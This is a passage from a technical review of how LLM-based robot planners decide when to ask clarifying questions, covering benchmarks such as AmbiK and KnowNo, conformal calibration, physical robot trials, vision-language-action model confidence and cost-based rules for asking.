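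Other collections define ambiguity differently, so their results are hard to compare. *AmbiK* counts 170 ambiguous tasks among KnowNo's 300 kitchen tasks, far more than the table above suggests, because the table leaves out choices that don't matter or that common sense settles. Park and colleagues' collection for CLARA has 636 ambiguous requests among 1,639, but these are open-ended, such as "cook something delicious", and a robot can often satisfy them without asking. In the 480 tasks of Situated Instruction Following, the robot doesn't know where to find an object and is meant to work it out from the surroundings and the person's location rather than ask.

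### What the planners did

*AmbiK* tested three conformal methods, KnowNo, LAP and LofreeCP, each with a target of 80% success. LofreeCP builds its scores from repeated answers and needs no letter probabilities. The paper also tested Binary, which uses a "Certain" or "Uncertain" label, and No Help, which never asks. The planners were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, all of which are now old.

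The next table shows results for two of the models. An ideal robot would ask in none of the clear tasks and all of the preference tasks. "Keywords found" is the average share of the expected words, such as "glass", that appear in the prediction set. The last column is the share of pairs in which the ambiguous task got the larger set or, for Binary, in which the model labelled the clear task certain and the ambiguous one uncertain.

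| Method and model | Asks, clear tasks | Asks, preference tasks | Keywords found, clear tasks | Keywords found, preference tasks | Tells the pair apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9% | 2% | 16% |
| KnowNo, Llama-3 | 52% | 50% | 36% | 17% | 40% |
| LAP, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 2% | 15% |
| LAP, Llama-3 | 8% | 8% | 29% | 13% | 40% |
| LofreeCP, GPT-4 | 22% | 18% | 14% | 12% | 20% |
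| LofreeCP, Llama-3 | 75% | 77% | 44% | 29% | 44% |
| Binary, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 69% | 33% | 3% |
| Binary, Llama-3 | 0% | 0% | 58% | 62% | 0% |

The team conclude that robots typically ask either always or never, but this is true of only some combinations of method and language model. LofreeCP with Llama-2 asked in at least 99% of tasks of every type, while other combinations asked about half or a fifth of the time. With all the methods, leaving a detail out of the instruction hardly changed how often the robot asked.

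For preference tasks, the team also compared each prediction set with the objects a person would hesitate between. If two containers are possible and the set includes only one, the overlap is one half. No method's average overlap reached 20%, and the average was usually 0.

Binary found more keywords than the conformal methods in most cases, and the team suggest that it may be more effective. This is weak evidence about when it asks for help. The team's help rate counts a question only when the set holds more than one option, and Binary writes only one, which probably explains its help rates of zero. Binary did label some tasks uncertain, since with Llama-2 it distinguished 17% of the pairs.

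The No Help results are harder to explain because No Help found 0% of the keywords with every model, even though it uses the same prompt as Binary to write its single option. The scoring must have treated the two differently, so these results can't support the team's claim that relying on the model's top choice is insufficient.

The team also contradict themselves about how well the methods tell clear tasks from ambiguous ones. They write that none except LofreeCP reaches 10%, but in their table KnowNo scores between 16% and 40% when one model does the whole job, and LAP reaches 40% with Llama-3.

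Even the higher figures may not show that a planner noticed the ambiguity. With GPT-4, KnowNo's sets never held more than one option, so the ambiguous task could have the larger set only if the clear task's set was empty, and the team's definition excludes such pairs. With Llama-3, set sizes vary so much that the ambiguous task would often get the larger set by chance. A fair test would also count how often the clear task got the larger set.

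### Why coverage fell so far short

With this target, the sets should have contained the right step in about 80% of tasks, no matter how old or weak the model was. Instead, they often contained less than a fifth of the keywords. The small calibration set of 100 tasks can't be the main reason, because at this target 99% of calibration sets of that size give coverage above roughly 70%.

Several choices in the experiment are better explanations:

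- The model wrote four options, and the team didn't add "an option not listed here". If the right step isn't among the four, no cut-off can put it in the set.
- Two of the three examples in the prompt pair one sensible step with three silly ones, such as using crackers to open a bottle of honey. A model that copies this pattern will list one container and three absurdities when it should list both containers.
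- In calibration, any of the objects a person might want counted as right. In testing, only the one the person wanted did. A set with just the plastic container could therefore pass in calibration and fail in the test.
- Keyword matching is not the same as coverage. A set with the right step in unexpected words can score 0, and one with half the expected words scores 50%.
- The calibration tasks had equal numbers of the three types, while the full collection has far fewer safety tasks. This probably mattered least.

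The calibrated values suggest a more basic problem. KnowNo's value is 1.00 with both GPT models. If this were the highest nonconformity score that passes, every option would pass and the robot would always ask. It never asked, so the value seems to have worked as a minimum confidence that only a near-certain option could meet. Correct calibration gives such a cut-off only if the model was almost certain of an acceptable option in about four out of five calibration tasks. The test results look nothing like that, so either the calibration and test tasks were scored very differently, or the calculation contains a mistake.

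The team also treat an empty set as a failure to answer, whereas KnowNo's rule is to ask for help. They print the sets GPT-3.5 produced for three randomly chosen pairs, and 12 of the 18 are empty. In all three pairs, KnowNo kept one sensible option for the clear task and none for the ambiguous one, so under its own rule the robot would have acted on every clear task and asked about every ambiguous one. Only one of those three questions was necessary by the team's standard, but this is much better than "never asks". Three pairs are too few to show that the pattern holds generally.

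As a check, the team ran KnowNo on its own 300 kitchen tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo. It succeeded on 79% of them, one point below the 80% target. The paper gives the help rate as 80% in the text and 85% in the table. Ren and colleagues had reported 87% success and 86% help with an earlier GPT-3.5 and a target of 85%, so the lower target may account for most of the difference in success.

The team see this as a sign that KnowNo's tasks are simple and uniform. They are, but LAP succeeded on only 17% of the same tasks and LofreeCP on 14%. A correctly calibrated method shouldn't miss an 80% target by that much on any tasks that match its calibration set. These results point more to how the team implemented or scored the methods than to the difficulty of kitchen language.

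*AmbiK* shows how easily the conformal bound stops holding when someone rebuilds the system and leaves out a detail such as the fifth option, but it doesn't refute the bound itself. Its paired instructions are still useful because an engineer can see directly whether a planner responds differently when one word is missing.

### How often people ask

Neither collection shows how often everyday instructions need a clarifying question. According to figures cited in *AmbiK*, clarification requests make up about 4% of spontaneous conversation between people and 11% of conversations in which one person follows another's instructions.

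In *On the Means for Clarification in Dialogue*, Purver, Ginzburg and Healey examined about 150,000 words of recorded British speech, taking 200 turns from each of 59 transcripts. Just under 4% of the sentences in everyday conversation were clarification requests, or just under 3% with lessons and business meetings included. Many of these requests were not about ambiguity. About 35% asked which word the speaker had used, and more than a quarter of all requests were stock phrases such as "Pardon?" or "Eh?".

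The 11% comes from a drawing game called CoDraw. One player describes a clip-art scene by text message, and the other, the drawer, tries to rebuild it without seeing it. Madureira and Schlangen (2023), in *Instruction Clarification Requests in Multimodal Collaborative Dialogue Games*, had annotators go through the messages from 9,993 games. They found that 11.36% of the drawers' messages were requests for more information about an instruction.

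The two percentages measure different things because the CoDraw figure leaves out messages from the player who gives the instructions. With both players' messages included, the rate is about 5.7%, not far above the rate in ordinary talk. But typed messages can't be misheard, so nearly all of CoDraw's requests are about the instruction itself.

The rate also depends on the task and the definition. For a collection of 509 Minecraft building games, one group of annotators classed 26% of messages as clarification questions, and another group put 19% in a similar category. In about 3,000 conversations from TEACh, where one person directs another through chores in a simulated home, annotators marked 675 requests for further information about an instruction, fewer than one for every four conversations.

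Some larger collections can't show how often people ask questions. DialFRED has 53,000 questions and answers about household instructions, but its contributors watched videos of someone else's task, wrote a question that might help and then answered it themselves. In another collection, IGLU, a player working alone follows written instructions and may ask one question, which nobody answers. Madureira and Schlangen (2024) argue in *Taking Action Towards Graceful Interaction* that such data can show what a question looks like but not when a person would really ask one. A robot trained on DialFRED might learn to word its questions well but ask them at the wrong times.

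CoDraw's requests are also about different things from those in the robot tests. Madureira and Schlangen list what the drawers asked about, from most to least often: how objects relate to each other, where they go, which version of the boy or girl to use, which way things face, how big they are, and which of several objects the other player meant. "Which bowl?" belongs in the last group. A drawing game produces many questions about position, so the order would be different in a kitchen, but a test that mostly involves choosing between similar objects may miss much of what people need to ask.

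People don't always ask when they should, either. In 59% of the CoDraw games, the drawer asked nothing. Madureira and Schlangen can't tell whether those drawers understood everything or didn't bother to ask. Mistakes also mattered little, because players could undo any action and the instruction-giver could look at the drawing once. So the 11% rate records how often people chose to ask and shouldn't be treated as a target for robots.

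The decision to ask is also hard to predict from the instruction. A model that Madureira and Schlangen trained to predict it reached an average precision of 0.35, compared with 0.11 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Removing the instruction-giver's earlier messages made almost no difference, but removing the drawer's earlier messages hurt performance nearly as much as removing the whole conversation. The model seems to have learned which drawers tend to ask. In their later study, training a model to choose the drawing actions as well helped only to a limited extent, though they had expected it to improve learning. Deciding what to ask about was easier to learn than deciding when to ask.

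Speakers also adapt to their listeners. Madureira and Schlangen follow the linguist Herbert Clark in assuming that two people try to keep their joint effort low. A vague instruction is fine if answering a question takes less effort than spelling everything out. A person who knows that the robot will ask may say less, and one who finds its questions tiresome may say more. The mix of vague and detailed instructions in a household could therefore change after the robot arrives, and a calibration set collected in the first week would no longer match what people say.

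If ambiguity is as rare at home as in these conversations, most of a cautious robot's questions will be unnecessary. In Liang and colleagues' test, KnowNo asked for help on 51% of clear instructions. If 10 of every 100 instructions needed a question, KnowNo would at that rate ask about 46 of the 90 clear ones and at most 10 of the others, so more than four in five of its questions would be unnecessary. Calibrating it on a mixture with so many clear instructions would probably raise the cut-off and prevent some of the unnecessary questions.

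### Whether newer models ask at the right moments

In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested newer models on instructions from real people. In their puzzle, a person sees a target pattern of four pieces and tells an AI partner which pieces to place. The AI sees 24 pieces, many of them alike, but not the pattern. The researchers replayed recorded games to three OpenAI models, giving them the board as a picture or a written description, and counted how often each model asked a clarifying question.

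| Model | Asks, board as a picture | Asks, board as text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5 | 16.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.2% | 8.8% |

These rates are on either side of CoDraw's 11%, but the puzzle required many more questions. GPT-4.1 picked the right piece only 53% of the time with pictures. GPT-5 asked questions more than twice as often as the later GPT-5.5, so newer models don't necessarily ask more.

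Poelitz and colleagues used the moves in the original games to check whether the models asked questions at the right moments. With pictures, GPT-5 asked on 22.3% of the turns where the original AI player had chosen the wrong piece and on 11.1% of those where it had chosen the right one. With text, the rates were 29.4% and 26.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The other two models asked too rarely to show any pattern. The comparison is rough, since a turn that misled the original player may have been easy for GPT-5, but with both pictures and text, GPT-5 asked nothing on most of the turns that player got wrong.

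The models can estimate their own uncertainty to some extent. When Poelitz and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to spread its belief over all the pieces, it gave the piece it had placed an average of 55%, close to its real accuracy. The raw token probabilities, the kind of score that KnowNo uses, averaged 97%. However, the stated beliefs were hardly better than the token probabilities at separating right choices from wrong ones. If a model expressed doubt whenever its belief was more spread out than usual, it would flag 57% to 68% of the wrong placements across the three models, but also 41% to 48% of the right ones.

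When the researchers made the wording vaguer, the models became less certain and held back more often. For each step towards vaguer wording, the share of turns on which GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 placed a piece fell by about 24 percentage points. When the researchers kept the wording and put similar pieces on the board instead, accuracy fell by 12 to 25 points per step, but the models placed pieces about as readily as before. Often the model favoured a look-alike over the right piece and was almost as confident as before. Some of these mistakes may come from poor vision, since GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 did better when the board was given as text, but the pattern also appeared with text.

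KnowNo's tabletop test and *AmbiK* both create ambiguity by making the instruction's wording vaguer, which these models detect more easily than a change in the scene. In a kitchen, the words often stay the same while the scene changes. Someone who has said "put the bowl in the microwave" every day for a month will say it again on the day a metal bowl is also on the counter. A test of this would keep the instruction fixed and add the metal bowl.

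## Trials in which robots carry out the task

In a written test, a task succeeds if the planner's set contains the right step, but a physical robot must also find the object, grip it and put it in the right place. Someone has to reset the table after every attempt, so researchers run far fewer physical trials than written ones.

### KnowNo on three robots

In 2023, Ren and colleagues tried KnowNo on three physical robots, with PaLM-2L as the planner. In the first set of trials, a robot arm had to sort three toy food items on a table, putting the ones a person liked on a blue plate and the others on a green plate. The person was imaginary and had fixed tastes, but the prompt gave those tastes for only 10 of the 28 toys. For the rest, the planner could guess from the examples or the robot could ask a question such as "Do you like peanut butter or not?" Only about one in 25 possible scenes contains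 only listed toys, so nearly every trial involved some guessing.

The researchers calibrated KnowNo over whole tasks, with a target success rate of 75%. They compared it with Simple Set, which adds up uncalibrated scores. They first used a simulation to find the setting at which Simple Set made as many planning errors as KnowNo, then ran 50 physical trials with each method.

The second robot had wheels and an arm and worked at the counter of a real office kitchen. It received the seven kinds of kitchen instruction described earlier, with a target of 85%. Ren and colleagues don't report how many kitchen trials they ran.

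| Task | Method | Right plan | Task finished | Robot asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | At 58% of steps, in 92% of trials |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | At 72% of steps, in 100% of trials |
| Sorting food | Never asks | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | In 67% of trials |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | In 81% of trials |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | Never |

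KnowNo's robot asked roughly 1.7 questions to sort three toys, and Simple Set's asked roughly 2.2, assuming one step per toy. A person at the table could have sorted the toys faster. Some questions may have been only about which toy to take first, which made no difference.

In the kitchen trials, a robot that asked 67 questions per 100 tasks finished 76% of them, compared with 51% for a robot that never asked. That is one extra finished task for every 2.7 questions, compared with one for every nearly five questions in the sorting trials.

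The third robot had two arms, neither of which could reach the whole table. If someone asked for a mango without saying where they were standing, the robot couldn't tell which arm to use. Ren and colleagues made every instruction in this setting ambiguous. The planner succeeded in 84% of scenes and asked for help in 92%. In ten physical trials, the robot succeeded nine times and asked for help nine times.

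### Right plans and unfinished tasks

KnowNo's guarantee covers only the "right plan" column of the table. In the kitchen, the planner beat its 85% target, but the robot finished only 76% of the tasks. If a wrong plan never leads to the right result, the two columns are related as follows:

share of tasks finished = share of right plans × share of right plans that the robot carries out

The kitchen robot planned correctly in about 87% of trials and completed the task in about 76%, so it carried out about 87% of its correct plans. The sorting arm carried out about 97% of its correct plans.

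The researchers made the trials easier for both robots in ways that a home robot could not rely on. They wrote fixed movement programs for some hard kitchen tasks, including putting the plastic bowl in the microwave, and gave the robot the positions of the objects. In the sorting trials, the vision software often confused toys of similar dark colours, such as the peanut butter and the meat patty, so the researchers avoided using them together.

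An engineer could compensate for clumsy execution by requiring the planner to be right more often. To finish 85% of kitchen tasks with a robot that successfully carries out 87% of its correct plans, the planner would have to be right about 97% of the time. With 400 calibration scenes and the Beta correction, the working error level would fall from about 11% to 1%. The four calibration scenes with the lowest confidence would then determine the cut-off, and the robot would ask many more questions. This wouldn't serve the user well, because they would have to answer extra questions about what they want to make up for the robot's failures in execution. A robot that successfully carries out only 84% of its correct plans couldn't reach the 85% target even if it asked about everything.

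Ren and colleagues name this as their method's main limitation and suggest including the uncertainty of vision and movement in the calibration. *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* partly does this by adding the plan's expected success rate to the planner's uncertainty score. The combined score correlated more strongly with whether execution succeeded than the other scores compared in the paper. The robot uses the combined score to decide whether to proceed, stop or ask for clarification.

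### What 50 trials can show

KnowNo's 74% in the sorting trials is 37 successes out of 50. Wilson's formula gives a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

A success rate of 74% over 50 trials gives a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 84%, so the trials are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about one in six to four in ten. The two-armed robot succeeded in nine of ten trials, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 60%.

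The 50 trials are too few to confirm the guarantee. The planner succeeded in 76% of them, close to the 75% target, but a sample this small can't distinguish 75% from the roughly 80% expected with the Beta correction. Measuring the success rate to within three percentage points either way would have taken about 800 trials.

Small differences between methods are just as uncertain. Simple Set asked for help in all 50 of its sorting trials and KnowNo in 46. If both methods were equally likely to get through a trial without asking, there would be about a 1 in 17 chance that all four question-free trials were KnowNo's. The per-step difference is stronger evidence, with KnowNo asking roughly 21 fewer questions over 150 decisions, although decisions within a trial aren't independent.

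Physical trials can detect large effects. The robot that never asked for help finished 38% of its sorting tasks, and a gap of 36 points is hard to explain by chance. Trials can also expose a false assumption, such as a list of objects that doesn't match what is on the table, and a few dozen attempts may be enough for that. Checking assumptions is probably the best use of robot time, because the proof of coverage needs no hardware test if its assumptions hold.

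### LAP on a robot without an arm

LAP, which multiplies each letter probability by a feasibility score, was also tested on a physical robot. Its developers had no mobile robot with an arm, so they gave KnowNo's kitchen tasks to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. It drove to the chosen object, a person put the object in its basket, and it drove on to the destination. A trial succeeded if the robot indicated the right actions, stopped within a metre of the target and faced it.

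GPT-4 was the planner. The best version of LAP combined two feasibility scores, one from the list of objects and one from a second prompt about whether the step was possible and safe. At a planning success rate of 70%, it asked for help in 42% of scenes, compared with 63% for KnowNo. The method was later renamed LBAP, and this reduction of a third is also its main real-world figure. As in the simulation, the comparison comes without a guarantee. It is also weak evidence of how well the robot carries out the steps, because a person did all the gripping.

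In a small side test more relevant to homes, the vision-language model LLaVA, rather than the researchers, listed the objects in 20 scenes. In four of them it listed something that wasn't there. LAP's camera-based score helped to screen out these invented objects. With so few scenes, the true share of scenes with such errors could be from about 6% to 44%, but even 6% would matter for a bound that assumes a correct list.

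### Choosing among movements

KnowNo picks a written step and leaves the movement to other software. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, a group at Carnegie Mellon University calibrates the choice among movements, a method they call uncertainty-aware policy steering. In one test task, the robot must put a green cup in one of two bins, marked "clean" and "dirty". The movements come from a diffusion policy, a neural network that learns from demonstrations and can produce a different movement each time it runs. The group trained it on 100 demonstrations covering both bins.

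1. The policy generates ten candidate movements from the current camera images.
2. A world model, which predicts what the cameras would show after a movement, works out where each candidate leads. The policy plans only a short stretch at a time, and short stretches look much alike. The program therefore feeds each predicted image back to the policy and repeats this until it has predicted a whole phase, such as placing the cup.
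3. A vision-language model describes each predicted outcome in a sentence, for example that the cup is in the left bin. The program merges descriptions with the same meaning and adds the option "none of the above".
4. A second vision-language model gives each option a confidence score, and the options that pass a calibrated cut-off form the prediction set.
5. If the set contains a single movement, the robot makes it. If the set contains several options, the robot asks a question, adds the answer to the instruction and goes back to step 4. If only "none of the above" passes, the robot asks the person to take over and steer the arm with a hand controller.

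The person's corrections then train a small extra network that adjusts the original movements. The adjusted robot moves differently, so the group calibrates again.

The last option, "none of the above", covers a case that KnowNo can't detect. If the person wants the cup in the left bin but all ten candidate movements end at the right one, a planner that works with written steps would choose "put the cup in the left bin" with high confidence, and the robot would fail. When the options are the movements themselves, only "none of the above" fits, so the robot can ask for a demonstration.

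### A set with every acceptable option

When several steps are acceptable, KnowNo scores a calibration scene by the one with the highest confidence. The Carnegie Mellon group uses the lowest:

nonconformity score = 1 − lowest confidence in any acceptable option at any step

The request "store the cup in the bin, please" fits both bins, and a model might give the left bin a confidence of 0.55 and the right bin 0.42. KnowNo's score would be 0.45, and the stricter score would be 0.58. Calibrating with the stricter score lowers the confidence an option needs, so both bins pass and the robot asks which one the person means.

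The stricter score separates clear and ambiguous instructions well, because two acceptable options can't both have a confidence above 0.5. Ambiguous calibration cases therefore score at least 0.5, and nearly all scored between 0.5 and 0.7. Nearly all the other cases scored below 0.5. With 80 calibration cases and a target of 85%, the cut-off is the 69th smallest score, which falls among the ambiguous cases. The minimum confidence an option needs to pass is then between 0.3 and 0.5. If the model gives one bin a confidence of 0.8, no other option can pass, and the robot acts.

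The robot may ask which bin to use even when the person has just said that any bin will do. The group's list of ambiguous instructions includes "move the cup into any bin so the table is usable", but the method requires both bins in the set, so the robot is supposed to ask.

### Listing the person's possible intentions

Calibration alone would have made the robot ask too often, because the vision-language model was overconfident, especially when all the candidate movements ended in the same place. The group therefore has the model reason in stages. It first lists what the person might mean and how likely each meaning is, then scores the options separately for each meaning. The program combines the results:

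P(option) = sum over intentions of P(option | intention) × P(intention | instruction)

The paper's example is the instruction "Put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", when every candidate movement puts the block in the right-hand hole. Asked directly, the model strongly favours that hole. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model gives a 0.7 chance that the person is right-handed. The right-hand hole then gets 0.7, and "none of the above", which is correct if the person is left-handed, gets 0.3. With a cut-off of 0.25, both options pass and the robot asks. If the person answers "left", only "none of the above" should remain, and the robot asks for a demonstration.

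Across the test tasks, this method gave the best balance between covering the right options and asking few questions. When the model instead reasoned step by step before scoring, it often treated clear instructions as ambiguous, and the robot asked for help almost every time.

The scores were also numbers that the model itself wrote. The group tried letter probabilities too, but these often favoured particular options and gave worse results. Calibration can therefore work with a model's stated confidence when letter probabilities aren't available.

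### Results with a cup and a block

The group tested each task on 40 cases, half of them ambiguous. These are the success rates for the cup, with 20 trials behind each figure:

| Version | Clear instructions | Ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy alone | 35% | 35% |
| Choosing among movements, uncalibrated | 80% | 50% |
| Calibrated, with questions | 85% | 65% |
| Calibrated, after learning from corrections | 90% | 80% |

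The results fall in the order one would hope for, but 50% and 65% differ by only three trials. The final version succeeded in 34 of 40 trials (85%), which is compatible with a true rate between 71% and 93%. The calibration set is also small. With 80 cases and the plain cut-off rule, about one set in ten gives coverage below 80%.

The proof bounds how often the robot chooses correctly between acting, asking a question and requesting a demonstration, so a justified request counts as a success even if the task is unfinished. By this measure, the calibrated robot was right in 90% of the cup trials before it learned from any corrections. In a simulation of placing a square nut on a peg, the final version finished 70% of clear tasks and 65% of ambiguous ones. Counting justified requests as successes raises these figures to 90% and 75%.

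The guarantee assumes that the world model predicts outcomes correctly and that the descriptions of those outcomes are accurate. The group attributes the weaker results in the simulated task and in a physical task of fitting a block into a hole to the difficulty of predicting precise contact between objects.

In the cup task, the group drew the test instructions from the same list they had used for calibration. The test included new movements but no new wording, so the result doesn't show how the robot would handle an unfamiliar instruction. In the simulated task, they kept the test instructions separate from the calibration instructions.

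The researchers also measured the share of time steps in each attempt that needed human input. The two comparison methods were HG-DAgger, in which a person watches and takes over at will, and EnsembleDAgger, in which the robot hands over control when several versions of its policy disagree. The table gives the averages.

| Task | Uncertainty-aware steering | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
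| Cup in bin (physical) | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Block in hole (physical) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Nut on peg (simulated) | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

These figures count a question as a single time step. In an attempt of 300 steps, one question would add about 0.003, even if the person had to stop what they were doing, read it and think for ten seconds. Counting the person's time more realistically could easily erase the advantage over HG-DAgger in the block task, which is only 0.01. But the figures also leave out the effort of watching the robot throughout, which HG-DAgger requires.

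### Models that output movements directly

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements, with no written plan in between. Some produce movements as sequences of tokens, much as a language model produces text. The tokens have probabilities, but they stand for small motor commands, so there is no short list of options whose probabilities can be calibrated. A low probability may mean only that there are several good ways to grip a carrot. Mistakes also tend to build up gradually, as when a gripper drifts away from its target.

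Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, trained a small separate network to decide from the token probabilities when the robot should ask for help. For every token of the next movement, a program computes four numbers: how widely the probability spreads over the possible tokens, how unlikely the chosen token was, and two estimates that separate uncertainty caused by the situation from uncertainty caused by gaps in the model's knowledge. The network takes these numbers for the whole sequence of tokens and outputs the probability that the robot needs help at that step.

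The researchers collected the data on a physical arm in a toy kitchen. The robot made 160 attempts at four tasks, such as lifting a carrot or putting corn in a pot, and 469 more with objects in new positions or unfamiliar objects. The researchers also simulated 500 attempts. They trained one version of the network on labels marking whether the movement at each step contributed to the task, and another only on whether each attempt succeeded.

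For comparison, they used conformal prediction with one uncertainty score per step, and set the cut-off to miss at most 20% of the steps where the robot needed help. These are the results on the first 160 attempts, judged against the step labels:

| Method | Accuracy | Requests that were justified | Needed requests that it made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on step labels | 89% | 80% | 78% |
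| Network trained on outcomes only | 76% | 85% | 19% |
| Conformal prediction, entropy score | 48% | 32% | 82% |

Conformal prediction met its guarantee, missing only 18% of the steps where the robot needed help. But about two thirds of the robot's requests were unnecessary, because a single average of the token uncertainties is a poor measure of whether it needs help. An engineer could calibrate the trained network's output instead, which might keep the guarantee with fewer false alarms.

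The network trained on step labels made about 0.7 requests per successful attempt and seven per failed one. The network trained on outcomes made 0.1 and 1.6, respectively, and usually made its first request later. Step labels take much more work, and whether a movement contributes to a task is partly a matter of opinion. All the methods did worse when the objects changed. Karli and colleagues compared the requests with the labels but didn't have a person answer the requests, so the results don't show how many failures a timely answer would have prevented.

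Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, asked whether these models' confidence matches how often they succeed. They worked entirely in simulation, because measuring calibration on physical robots would take thousands of runs. They tested four models on up to four sets of tasks, with 500 attempts per set. They measured confidence as the average probability of the chosen tokens, usually before the robot had moved.

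For two of the models, OpenVLA and MolmoAct, calibration was generally better on the tasks where they succeeded more often. The other two showed no clear pattern. Two simple corrections helped:

- **Rewording the instruction.** A language model wrote 20 versions of each instruction, and the program averaged the confidence scores over them. This cut OpenVLA's calibration error, the average gap between confidence and success rate, by up to about 40%.
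- **Correcting each kind of movement separately.** The gripper's opening and the wrist's rotation, for example, had different errors. Adjusting each one separately reduced the error by almost 20% in some cases, compared with a single correction for all of them.

In the models tested for changes over the course of a task, confidence became more reliable until about halfway through, then stopped improving or got worse. This is probably because the confidence score applies only to the next movement, not the whole task. After knocking over a bottle, a robot may be very sure of its next movement even though the task has already failed.

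Zollo and Zemel propose a rule that stops the robot if its confidence is unusually low for that point in the task and the gripper is close to an object. They illustrate it with the instruction "put the wine bottle on the rack". In one attempt, the rule would have stopped the robot before it knocked the bottle over. It would also have stopped the robot in another attempt, which succeeded.

Both studies used clear instructions, so neither shows whether these models detect ambiguous ones. A model's uncertainty about how to reach for a metal bowl may be low even when the person meant the plastic one. Some of the simulated tasks would be easy to adapt to test this. For example, one instruction is to pick up the black bowl "between the plate and the ramekin", and without those last words it would not specify which black bowl to take.

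## Simulated collaboration with a charge for each question

The calibrated methods so far limit how often a robot fails, whatever the failure costs. A rival approach puts a price on both mistakes and questions, and the robot asks when

chance of error × cost of the mistake > cost of a question.

If the penalty is 20 for a mistake and 1 for a question, the robot should ask once its chance of error passes 1/20, or 5%. Only the ratio of the two penalties matters, so the unit can be seconds, money or annoyance.

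### A metal bowl and a wrong soda

Because the threshold depends on the cost of the mistake, the robot can be careless about drinks and careful about fire. The costs in this table are invented:

| Possible mistake | Cost, if a question costs 1 | Chance of error at which the robot starts asking |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing the wrong soda | 2 | 50% |
| Throwing away food that someone wanted | 20 | 5% |
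| Putting a metal bowl in the microwave | 500 | 0.2% |

A single conformal cut-off doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. Suppose the planner gives its top option a confidence of 0.9 and one alternative 0.1, and the top option is a Coke in one scene and the metal bowl in another. With a cut-off of 0.21, KnowNo acts in both scenes. With a cut-off of 0.08, it asks in both. Under the expected-loss rule, the robot brings the Coke but asks about the bowl, because bringing the Coke has an expected loss of 0.2 and using the bowl has one of 50.

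Charges can also change which action the robot takes. If the charge for wrongly using the plastic bowl is only 2, the expected loss from using it is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, far below 50. The robot would still ask if a question carried a charge of 1. If the person is on the phone and the charge is 3, the robot would use the plastic bowl, even though the planner gives the metal one a higher probability of being right.

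*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how stakes affect language models that don't control robots. A right answer was worth 1 point when the model guessed an animal and 10 when it diagnosed a disease. The study compared a method that weighs the value of each question against the charge for asking it with simpler rules, such as asking until the model's confidence passes a fixed threshold. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned rule in 18 of 20 combinations of task and charge.

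The simple formula assumes that a question always settles the matter. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, drop this assumption. Their simulated robot has failed at a task, for example by dropping an object, and must either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person for the cause. A right repair costs 1, a wrong one adds 10 and a question costs 3. The person names the right cause 80% of the time, gives a useless reply 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. If p is the chance that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected costs are

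acting: 11 − 10p

asking: 6 − 1.5p.

A robot that is right 40% of the time has an expected loss of 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. At 80%, the expected loss is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking, so it should act. The two losses are equal at 59%. If the answerer were always right, they would be equal at 70%, so unreliable answers lower the level of confidence at which the robot should act.

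### The case for stating an error rate instead

Few owners could say how many questions they would accept to avoid a ruined microwave, and the answer changes when a baby is asleep. A limit on failures, such as at most 15 in 100 tasks, is easy to state, and anyone can check it by counting.

The conformal bound holds even when the planner's scores are inaccurate, but the expected-loss rule depends on their accuracy. If the planner estimates a 3% chance of error when the true chance is 30%, the rule computes an expected loss of 0.6 for a mistake with a loss of 20. The robot acts, although its true expected loss is 6.

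But a cut-off also implies a judgement about how bad a mistake is compared with a question. With two options whose confidences add up to 1, a cut-off of 0.21 makes the robot act when its chance of error is below 21%. The expected-loss rule does the same if the penalty for a mistake is about five times the charge for a question. The user never sees this ratio, and it varies with the confidences. If they are 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, only the first option passes the cut-off, and the robot acts with a 60% chance of error.

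Because the models' confidence is unreliable, Pathak and Krishna measure how often each model is right and put that figure into the formula instead. They used only 25 episodes per type of failure, so for a model that was right about 32% of the time, the 95% interval runs from roughly 17% to 52%. The highest charge at which a question is worthwhile could therefore be anywhere from 3.6 to 6.5.

Stating the costs in the prompt didn't work as a substitute for calculating when to ask. Pathak and Krishna told six open vision-language models the price of a question and raised it from 1 to 10. Three of the models asked every time at every price. A fourth, Llama, asked in only 19–29% of episodes, even at low prices, when it should always have asked. An engineer therefore has to do the calculation outside the model.

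### Conformal sets with costs attached

Some statisticians combine the two approaches. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) considers a cautious decision-maker who knows only the prediction set. The best rule is to find each action's worst result across the answers in the set, then choose the action whose worst result is least bad. The actual result is no worse than this worst case in at least a share 1 − ε of cases. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) connects this focus on the worst case with prediction sets not including figures for risk.

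A robot could treat asking as another action, with a penalty of 1. If its set of likely options contains two sodas and bringing the wrong one has a penalty of 0.5, it brings either. If the set contains both a metal and a plastic bowl, the robot asks, because the worst penalty is 500 for using the metal bowl, 2 for the plastic one, and 1 for asking. The weakness is that the robot considers penalties only after the set is complete. If the planner assigns such high confidence to the metal bowl that no other option passes the cut-off, the robot uses it without asking.

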